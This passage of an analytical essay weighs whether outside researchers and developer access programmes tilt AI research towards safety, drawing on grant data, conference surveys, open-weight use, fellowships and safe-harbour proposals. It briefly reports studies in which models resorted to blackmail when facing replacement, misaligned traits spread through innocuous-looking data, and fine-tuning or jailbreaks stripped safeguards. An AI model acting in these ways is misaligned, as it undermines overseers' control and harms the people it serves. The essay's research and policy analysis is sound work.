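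Spending data have similar gaps. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset that runs to June 2026, lists about $335 million in AI safety grants since the start of 2024, an average of about $134 million a year. US government agencies other than the Defense Department gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research in 2021, according to *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* (Eastwood, 2023). The yearly average for safety grants is 9 per cent of that amount, but this is not safety's share of AI research funding, because the years differ, the safety grants come from several countries, and some of them pay for training and policy work.

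There is even less evidence about work inside the companies. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power over four years to a new safety team, Superalignment. It disbanded the team in May 2024. The promised share is about the same as the highest figure for company papers in the study by Strauss and colleagues, but a promise is poor evidence of how much a company devotes to safety. An audited breakdown of staff and computing power by purpose would be much better evidence, and developers could provide one without revealing their methods.

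### Safety papers at the main conferences

Another survey of safety papers covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 and classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety:

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
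|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Only nine papers were about control, keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to. Much safety research is never presented at these conferences, so the survey is a better measure of how far safety has spread through mainstream machine learning than of the state of the safety field.

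The shares are lower than those of Strauss and colleagues, partly because the survey put fairness and general reliability in separate categories and compared safety with all of machine learning, not just generative AI. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* defined safety broadly but covered an even wider range of AI research, and put safety's share at about 2 per cent for the years up to 2023. Because the shares depend so much on definitions, it makes sense to compare outsiders and insiders only within a single survey.

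These data are enough to test whether most outsiders' work is on safety. Even if outsiders had written all 999 safety papers in 2026, safety would make up most of their work only if they had written fewer than 2,000 of the 11,979 accepted papers. But Liang and colleagues found that university teams write most AI research. Some of the remaining papers are about fairness or reliability, but most outsiders who publish at these conferences clearly do not work on safety.

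The share claim is harder to test, because the survey identified company and other affiliations only for the safety papers. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of them, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together they contributed to at most 232, about a tenth of the safety papers. To calculate safety shares, we would also need to know how many of the other 53,466 papers each company and university wrote. The data and code are public, so somebody could match those papers to their authors' employers. The comparison would be much larger than the one by Strauss and colleagues, although it would still miss unpublished company research.

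Anyone measuring outsiders' share of AI research would have to decide how to credit joint work. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107 safety papers, and in most of the others its researchers helped with or supervised a project that someone else led. Its contribution is therefore two and a half times as large if every paper with a DeepMind author is counted, rather than only those it led. MATS, a fellowship programme, led 48 papers, the most of any organisation in the survey, but many of its fellows have mentors at AI companies. Strauss and colleagues divided credit by authorship, which is a reasonable compromise but gives the person who had the idea no more credit than the person who ran the last experiment.

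Most of the growth in safety research has come from ordinary machine-learning researchers. In the survey, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a detected link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16 per cent. The survey probably missed about a tenth of such links, too few to change the result much. The list of 620 specialists may therefore miss most outside safety work.

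This gives some support to the share claim, because it suggests that outsiders with no special commitment to safety will work on it when the subject becomes prominent. But the share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made AI risk a public issue and Meta released the open-weight model Llama 2. The survey cannot show how much of the increase came from greater interest and how much from better access.

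### What researchers do with open weights

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, looked at access more directly. For the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, they reviewed about 550 well-cited papers that named one of eight families of open-weight models in the title or abstract. In 258 cases, the researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights. (Sixteen of these are duplicates, because some papers used more than one model.) Many papers appear in more than one row:

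| Use of the weights | Papers | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 174 | Adapting a model to a task, usually with a small set of examples |
| Examination | about 70 | Studying the model's internal parameters and processes |
| Compression | about 70 | Making the model smaller or cheaper to run |
| Modification | about 41 | Changing the model in other ways |
| Continued pretraining | about 21 | Adding general knowledge with a large body of text |
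| Combination | about 21 | Merging models or parts of models |
| Hardware benchmarking | 3 | Testing how models run on different machines |

Miller and colleagues explicitly left the purpose of the research out of their categories, and most of the categories include more than one purpose. Roughly a quarter of the papers are classed as examination, but that figure can't be used as the share of papers about safety. Some researchers fine-tuned a model to answer chemistry questions better, while others showed that fine-tuning models on a handful of harmful examples was enough to undo their safety training. Modification includes a faster way for a model to process long texts and changes to particular layers that help a model resist jailbreaks.

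Some projects serve both safety and capabilities. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton found a simpler way to train models on human preferences and used it to produce what they called the strongest model of its size. Like direct preference optimisation, the method can make a model better behaved, more useful or both. Examining models is closer to safety work, because people often do it to find out why a model behaves as it does, but what they learn can also help someone build a better model.

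Compression is easier to classify because it usually aims to make a model run faster or on cheaper hardware, which is capabilities work by definition. It can still help safety indirectly by allowing academics with few chips to study larger models.

The selection of papers probably understates outsiders' safety work. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only sent prompts to an open model, because researchers can do that with a closed model too. But prompting is how people test for jailbreaks, bias and false statements. Papers that name a model in the abstract may also be more likely to be about improving that model. To estimate a safety share, someone would have to classify each paper by purpose, including those that used only prompts.

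Outsiders often work for another company. Academics helped write 87 per cent of the papers and company researchers 50 per cent, with about 35 per cent involving both. Nvidia researchers, for instance, who had a commercial interest in making AI cheaper to run, compressed a model from the French company Mistral and released a smaller one that outperformed others of its size.

### Outsiders' contributions to capabilities

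Outsiders rarely build the most capable models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) counted 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022. Companies made 16 of them without outside partners, and universities made one. Liang and colleagues counted 25 state-of-the-art models from company teams that year and two from university teams.

But developers can use outsiders' ideas in models they build themselves. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 technical advances used in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. Of the 17 he recorded for DeepSeek-V3, 12 (71 per cent) came from outside DeepSeek, though these outsiders include large companies such as Google, whose researchers invented the transformer.

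About half of the advances could have been developed with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which a well-funded university group can afford. One of these was FlashAttention, the faster method for long texts that Miller and colleagues counted as a modification. University researchers developed it with the equivalent of two or three H100s, and at least seven other papers in the sample used it. For outsiders, lack of computing power is therefore a much bigger obstacle to training frontier models than to improving them.

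This may be changing. Barnett found that the hardware behind a typical advance has roughly doubled in power each year. If that continues, the median advance in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which would exclude most universities. His list of advances covers only successful ideas from published papers, and only the initial training of open models, so it misses whatever closed developers have invented and kept secret.

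Universities also contribute to capabilities by training people. Eastwood reports that roughly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs take jobs in industry, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier. A student's thesis counts as outside research, but their later work at a company counts as inside research, so surveys of papers by affiliation miss much of what universities add to both safety and capabilities.

Outsiders raise the ratio if they are responsible for a larger share of safety progress than of capabilities progress. On Barnett's figure for DeepSeek-V3, they would have to supply more than 71 per cent of safety progress. The headcount, in which 85 per cent of safety specialists worked outside four large companies, doesn't show that they do, because it measures people rather than useful results and draws the line between insiders and outsiders around different companies.

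The answer would also vary by developer. A company that does little safety research may get nearly all its safety methods from outside, so outsiders could easily contribute more to its safety than to its capabilities. At a company with a large safety team and many secret training methods, outsiders would contribute less to both, and it is hard to guess which contribution would be larger.

Someone could find out by listing the safety methods that a frontier developer uses and tracing where each one came from, as Barnett did for capabilities. Training on human preferences would belong on both the safety and capabilities lists, and a simple count would treat a minor filter as equal to a major advance. But the safety list would measure what developers take from outsiders, which is closer to the ratio claim than any count of papers or people.

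## Open release and targeted access

Outsiders' contributions to a developer's systems depend partly on the access the developer gives them. Bostrom wanted outsiders to help with safety without learning too much else about a project. Openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" to him, as long as it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. His advice requires only that a developer can give outsiders access that is more useful for safety than for capabilities, not that outsiders in general favour safety.

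Developers have three main ways to give outsiders access. They can publish a model's weights for anyone to download. They can sell access through an interface that lets customers send prompts to a model on the developer's computers and receive its answers. Or they can offer *targeted access*, which gives selected outsiders resources for safety work, including early or deeper access to models, free credits, grants, mentoring and fellowships.

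| | Open weights | Paid interface | Targeted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone who pays and accepts the terms | People whom the developer or funder selects |
| Safety work | Studying the model's internals, retraining it, repeating old experiments | Testing how the model responds to prompts | Whatever the programme supports, sometimes on unreleased models |
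| Capabilities work | Improving, compressing and adapting the model | Building products, sometimes fine-tuning | Mainly spillovers from safety work |
| Can the developer end access? | No | Yes | Yes |

### What outsiders can do with a model

Open weights help both safety and capabilities research. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that some interpretability and alignment research needs access to a model's parameters. Open weights also save other developers computing power, money and time. But anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and people sometimes weaken them by accident when they adapt a model with harmless data. The framework states these risks plainly, although Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models and has an interest in their benefits, helped write it.

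Model weights that are free to download can still be expensive to use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running the largest version of Llama 3.1 would take at least $200,000 worth of chips, and DeepSeek-V3 about $256,000 worth. Researchers can rent chips for less, but many use smaller models instead. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and found that the open-weight models in them had a median size of 8 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of the size of the largest Llama 3.1. Rival companies can more easily afford the hardware, so releasing a very large model may help capabilities work at companies more than safety work at universities, even if both groups want to use it.

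Researchers who use a model through an interface don't have to pay for the hardware to run it. When Solaiman and colleagues compared prices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output. Not counting the prompts, $1,000 bought about 67,000 answers of a thousand tokens each, which is plenty for many safety tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found in released models, including safeguards that failed in languages with little training data and ways to fine-tune safeguards away through a developer's own interface without detection.

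When a commercial chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked it. Longpre and colleagues add that researchers often need the probabilities behind each answer, the version of the model from before alignment training, and a model that doesn't change during the study. Interfaces rarely provide all of these.

### Who decides what outsiders work on

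Outsiders choose what to work on according to their own priorities and budgets under open release, while the programme's terms determine their work under targeted access. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outsiders want to do safety research, and a programme admits 100 of them. All its participants work on safety, but the share of all outsiders who want to do so is still 5 per cent.

Selection can nevertheless produce a larger tilt than open release. In the earlier example with a deadline, 500 outsiders joined 1,000 insiders, and 100 of the newcomers worked on safety. A programme could instead admit only safety researchers:

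| | Safety researchers | Capabilities researchers | Ratio | Control method ready | Dangerous system ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders alone | 100 | 900 | 0.111 | 12 years | 10 years |
| Open release, 500 outsiders | 200 | 1,300 | 0.154 | 6 years | 6.9 years |
| Targeted access, 100 outsiders | 200 | 900 | 0.222 | 6 years | 10 years |
| Targeted access, 25 outsiders | 125 | 900 | 0.139 | 9.6 years | 10 years |

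With 100 participants, the control method is ready four years before the dangerous system, compared with eleven months under open release. A programme with fewer than 39 participants would raise the ratio less than open release does, but it still wouldn't make the dangerous system arrive any sooner.

These figures leave out spillovers and assume that the participants would not otherwise have worked on safety. If 80 of the 100 would have done the same research with public models, the programme's contribution is only the work of the other 20 and any improvement in the work of the 80.

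### Fellowships

Anthropic's fellowship shows how much the terms matter. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, usually for four months. Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent of them have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts joined the company. Fellows choose among projects that Anthropic's researchers propose, and help shape them. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing. For cohorts from July 2026 onwards, Anthropic also advertises a stipend of $3,850 a week, which brings the four-month cost to roughly $125,000 per fellow, excluding mentors' time.

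One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) using only a handful of examples. Anthropic made the method a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models, so it would count as a safety technique that a frontier developer got from an outsider. Other fellows published a tool that partly reveals the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer.

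Another project found that models can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits. A teacher model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, provided both had started from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even when the researchers filtered the data rigorously.

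Some fellows' safety projects also demonstrate dangerous capabilities. One group built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Both defenders and attackers learned from this work that profitable automated attacks were possible.

The July advertisement goes further by recruiting fellows in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. These fellows may build training tasks that make Claude more capable in their own fields, as well as tasks related to safety. Anthropic calls some of the fellowship's projects "capabilities-focused". USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) again lists reinforcement learning among the tracks for January 2027. By default, Anthropic considers each applicant for every track, so the same person could do safety or capabilities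 work depending on where the company places them.

OpenAI (2026) limits its own fellowship to safety research. The pilot runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and the company sets the priority areas, such as robustness and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and mentors, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with open models and public interfaces. Both fellowships therefore depend on publicly available models and would probably become less productive if developers generally moved away from open weights.

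### Grants and access schemes

A fund with several backers can support safety research without tying it to one developer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The fund totalled £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, and OpenAI contributed about a fifth of it. The number of applications suggests that many outsiders would do safety research if someone paid for it, though some applicants may have relabelled work they were already doing.

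One grant supports economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who are studying, among other things, how an AI system's behaviour might change if its designers made it forget. Another supports Stanford researchers working on a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. An ordinary optimiser can reach many possible solutions, and researchers struggle to predict which one it will reach. The new optimiser's solutions should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer training towards safe results. But the project will also test whether a related change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, so even careful selection of projects does not rule out spillovers into capabilities.

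Researchers also cannot rely on such funds to continue. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

Many access schemes have little to do with AI safety. *After the Award* (2026) considered 15 programmes that offer academics AI models, money or computing power, and included ten in its study. Judging by their names, several are for scientists who use AI as a tool, such as Anthropic's Claude plan for scientists and its programme for the life sciences. Counting their members as AI safety researchers would overstate the share of outside researchers who work on safety.

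### What has changed since 2024

Some developers now offer outside safety researchers considerably more than they did in 2024, when *AI labs can boost external safety research* listed what each company provided:

| Developer | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Free interface access for some grant holders, credits of about $1,000 for some researchers, mentoring | Fellowships, money for the Alignment Project, employee-like access for a METR team |
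| OpenAI | Fine-tuning of some models, early access to GPT-4 for a few researchers | A safety fellowship, £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, embedded assessments by METR and three other groups |
| Microsoft | Nothing | Support for the Alignment Project |

In 2024 Meta's only entry was the release of Llama's weights, and xAI had none. Google DeepMind had released the weights of its Gemma models with tools for interpreting the models, published its tests for dangerous capabilities, and provided mentors.

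Funding and mentoring for outside researchers seem to have grown more than access to the internals of closed models. According to the 2024 list, only one outsider had deep access to Anthropic's models. METR's team now has much more access than most outsiders had then, but few others do, and an ordinary fellowship does not provide it.

### Permission and publication

Developers choose which researchers get access. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. Some applicants without connections never received a reply. These observations come from informal discussions among people who test AI systems, so they don't show how common the problem is. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or non-profits decide who gets a research account, which would make favouritism harder.

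Regulation could also make access less dependent on a company's goodwill. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce its rules for general-purpose models from August 2026, including by requesting access to the models. The code also covers access for external evaluators, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* translates those requirements into levels of model access, information and time. All three matter. For example, an evaluator with complete access for two days may learn less than one with ordinary access for three months.

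Selected researchers may have to accept limits on what they publish, as METR did at Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues describe others who censor themselves, either by sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts or by studying milder attacks because they don't know how a company will react to work on dangerous ones. A fellow who hopes for a job at the company has another reason to be careful. However, Anthropic's fellows have published unflattering results. In simulated companies, models from several developers resorted to blackmail and other harmful acts when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals.

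### Safe harbours

Researchers who pay for access like any other customer don't need a developer to select them, but the developer's terms may forbid the tests they want to run. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* gives the example of jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security. A researcher who does this risks a ban or legal action. Longpre and colleagues report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. A suspension can also stop a researcher's other work.

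Longpre and colleagues propose two protections for researchers. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. A *technical safe harbour* would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. One worry is that criminals would pose as researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted institutions authorise accounts in advance, or that suspended researchers get a transparent way to appeal. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour.

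Security researchers already have some protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research, but the policy did not clearly cover tests for bias or deception. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne introduced a standard form of authorisation and legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith (HackerOne, 2026). It also covers research on safety and unexpected behaviour, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, but it is voluntary. Companies may also insist on deciding for themselves what counts as good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that Meta and Anthropic reserved this decision for themselves even in their policies on security research.

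A safe harbour fits Bostrom's advice unusually well because it lets outsiders do more safety work, while rivals learn little that they couldn't already learn as paying customers.

### Models that disappear

Interface access has another disadvantage, because developers retire old models. Nearly half of the papers since 2023 in the sample that Dong and colleagues examined used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, the situation of all 20,575 papers that had used one was as follows:

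| What had happened to the closed models | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The developer had marked at least one for retirement or shut it down | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| The developer had shut down at least one | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Developers had shut down every one | 1,348 | 6.6% |

Only 14 per cent of the references to closed models named an exact version, so other researchers may not know which version to test, even when the model family is still available. Dong and colleagues also cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models, none of which could be fully reproduced.

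The sample covers language research in general, but safety research may suffer more than capabilities work. Researchers can try a better training method on whatever model they have, but to check a report that a particular model deceived its users, they need that model. Open weights avoid this problem as long as somebody keeps a copy. Developers could reduce it for closed models by keeping retired versions available to researchers, which would give rivals little help because the models would be out of date.

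### A study that could isolate the effect

Nobody has yet measured how a release changes the balance between safety and capabilities work, but researchers could try the kind of comparison used to study the mouse agreements. Some developers may sell access to a model first and publish its weights later, and different models become open at different times. Researchers could compare papers that use these models with papers that use similar models that stay closed.

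Researchers would run the statistical model from the mouse study twice, once for safety papers and once for capabilities papers. If the estimated effects of release are ψ_*s* and ψ_*c*, release multiplies the ratio of safety papers to capabilities papers by e^(ψ_*s* − ψ_*c*). For example, if safety papers rose by 60 per cent and capabilities papers by 40 per cent, the ratio would rise by 14 per cent. The count should include the developer's own papers, to capture some of the crowding out if the developer did less safety research after outsiders arrived.

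Dong and colleagues have published data on the models each paper used and on its authors' affiliations. Someone would still have to classify the papers by purpose, preferably without knowing when each model became open. Researchers might also switch from a closed model to a newly open one without doing any more work, so the study should cover everything they publish. The study's biggest weakness would be that rivals can use a released model without publishing anything, which would make release look better for safety than it is.

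For targeted access, the comparison should instead be between funded and unfunded finalists. The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 finalists, and the other 41 had also written proposals good enough to reach the last stage. If 80 per cent of the funded researchers and 60 per cent of the others were working on safety three years later, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 38. A study of this size could therefore detect only a large effect. The reviewers also presumably chose the stronger proposals, so the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of the money.

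A developer could run a better test by giving a random half of its qualified applicants access immediately and the rest access six months later. If the two groups' work differed during those six months by more than chance would produce, the difference would be due to the access.
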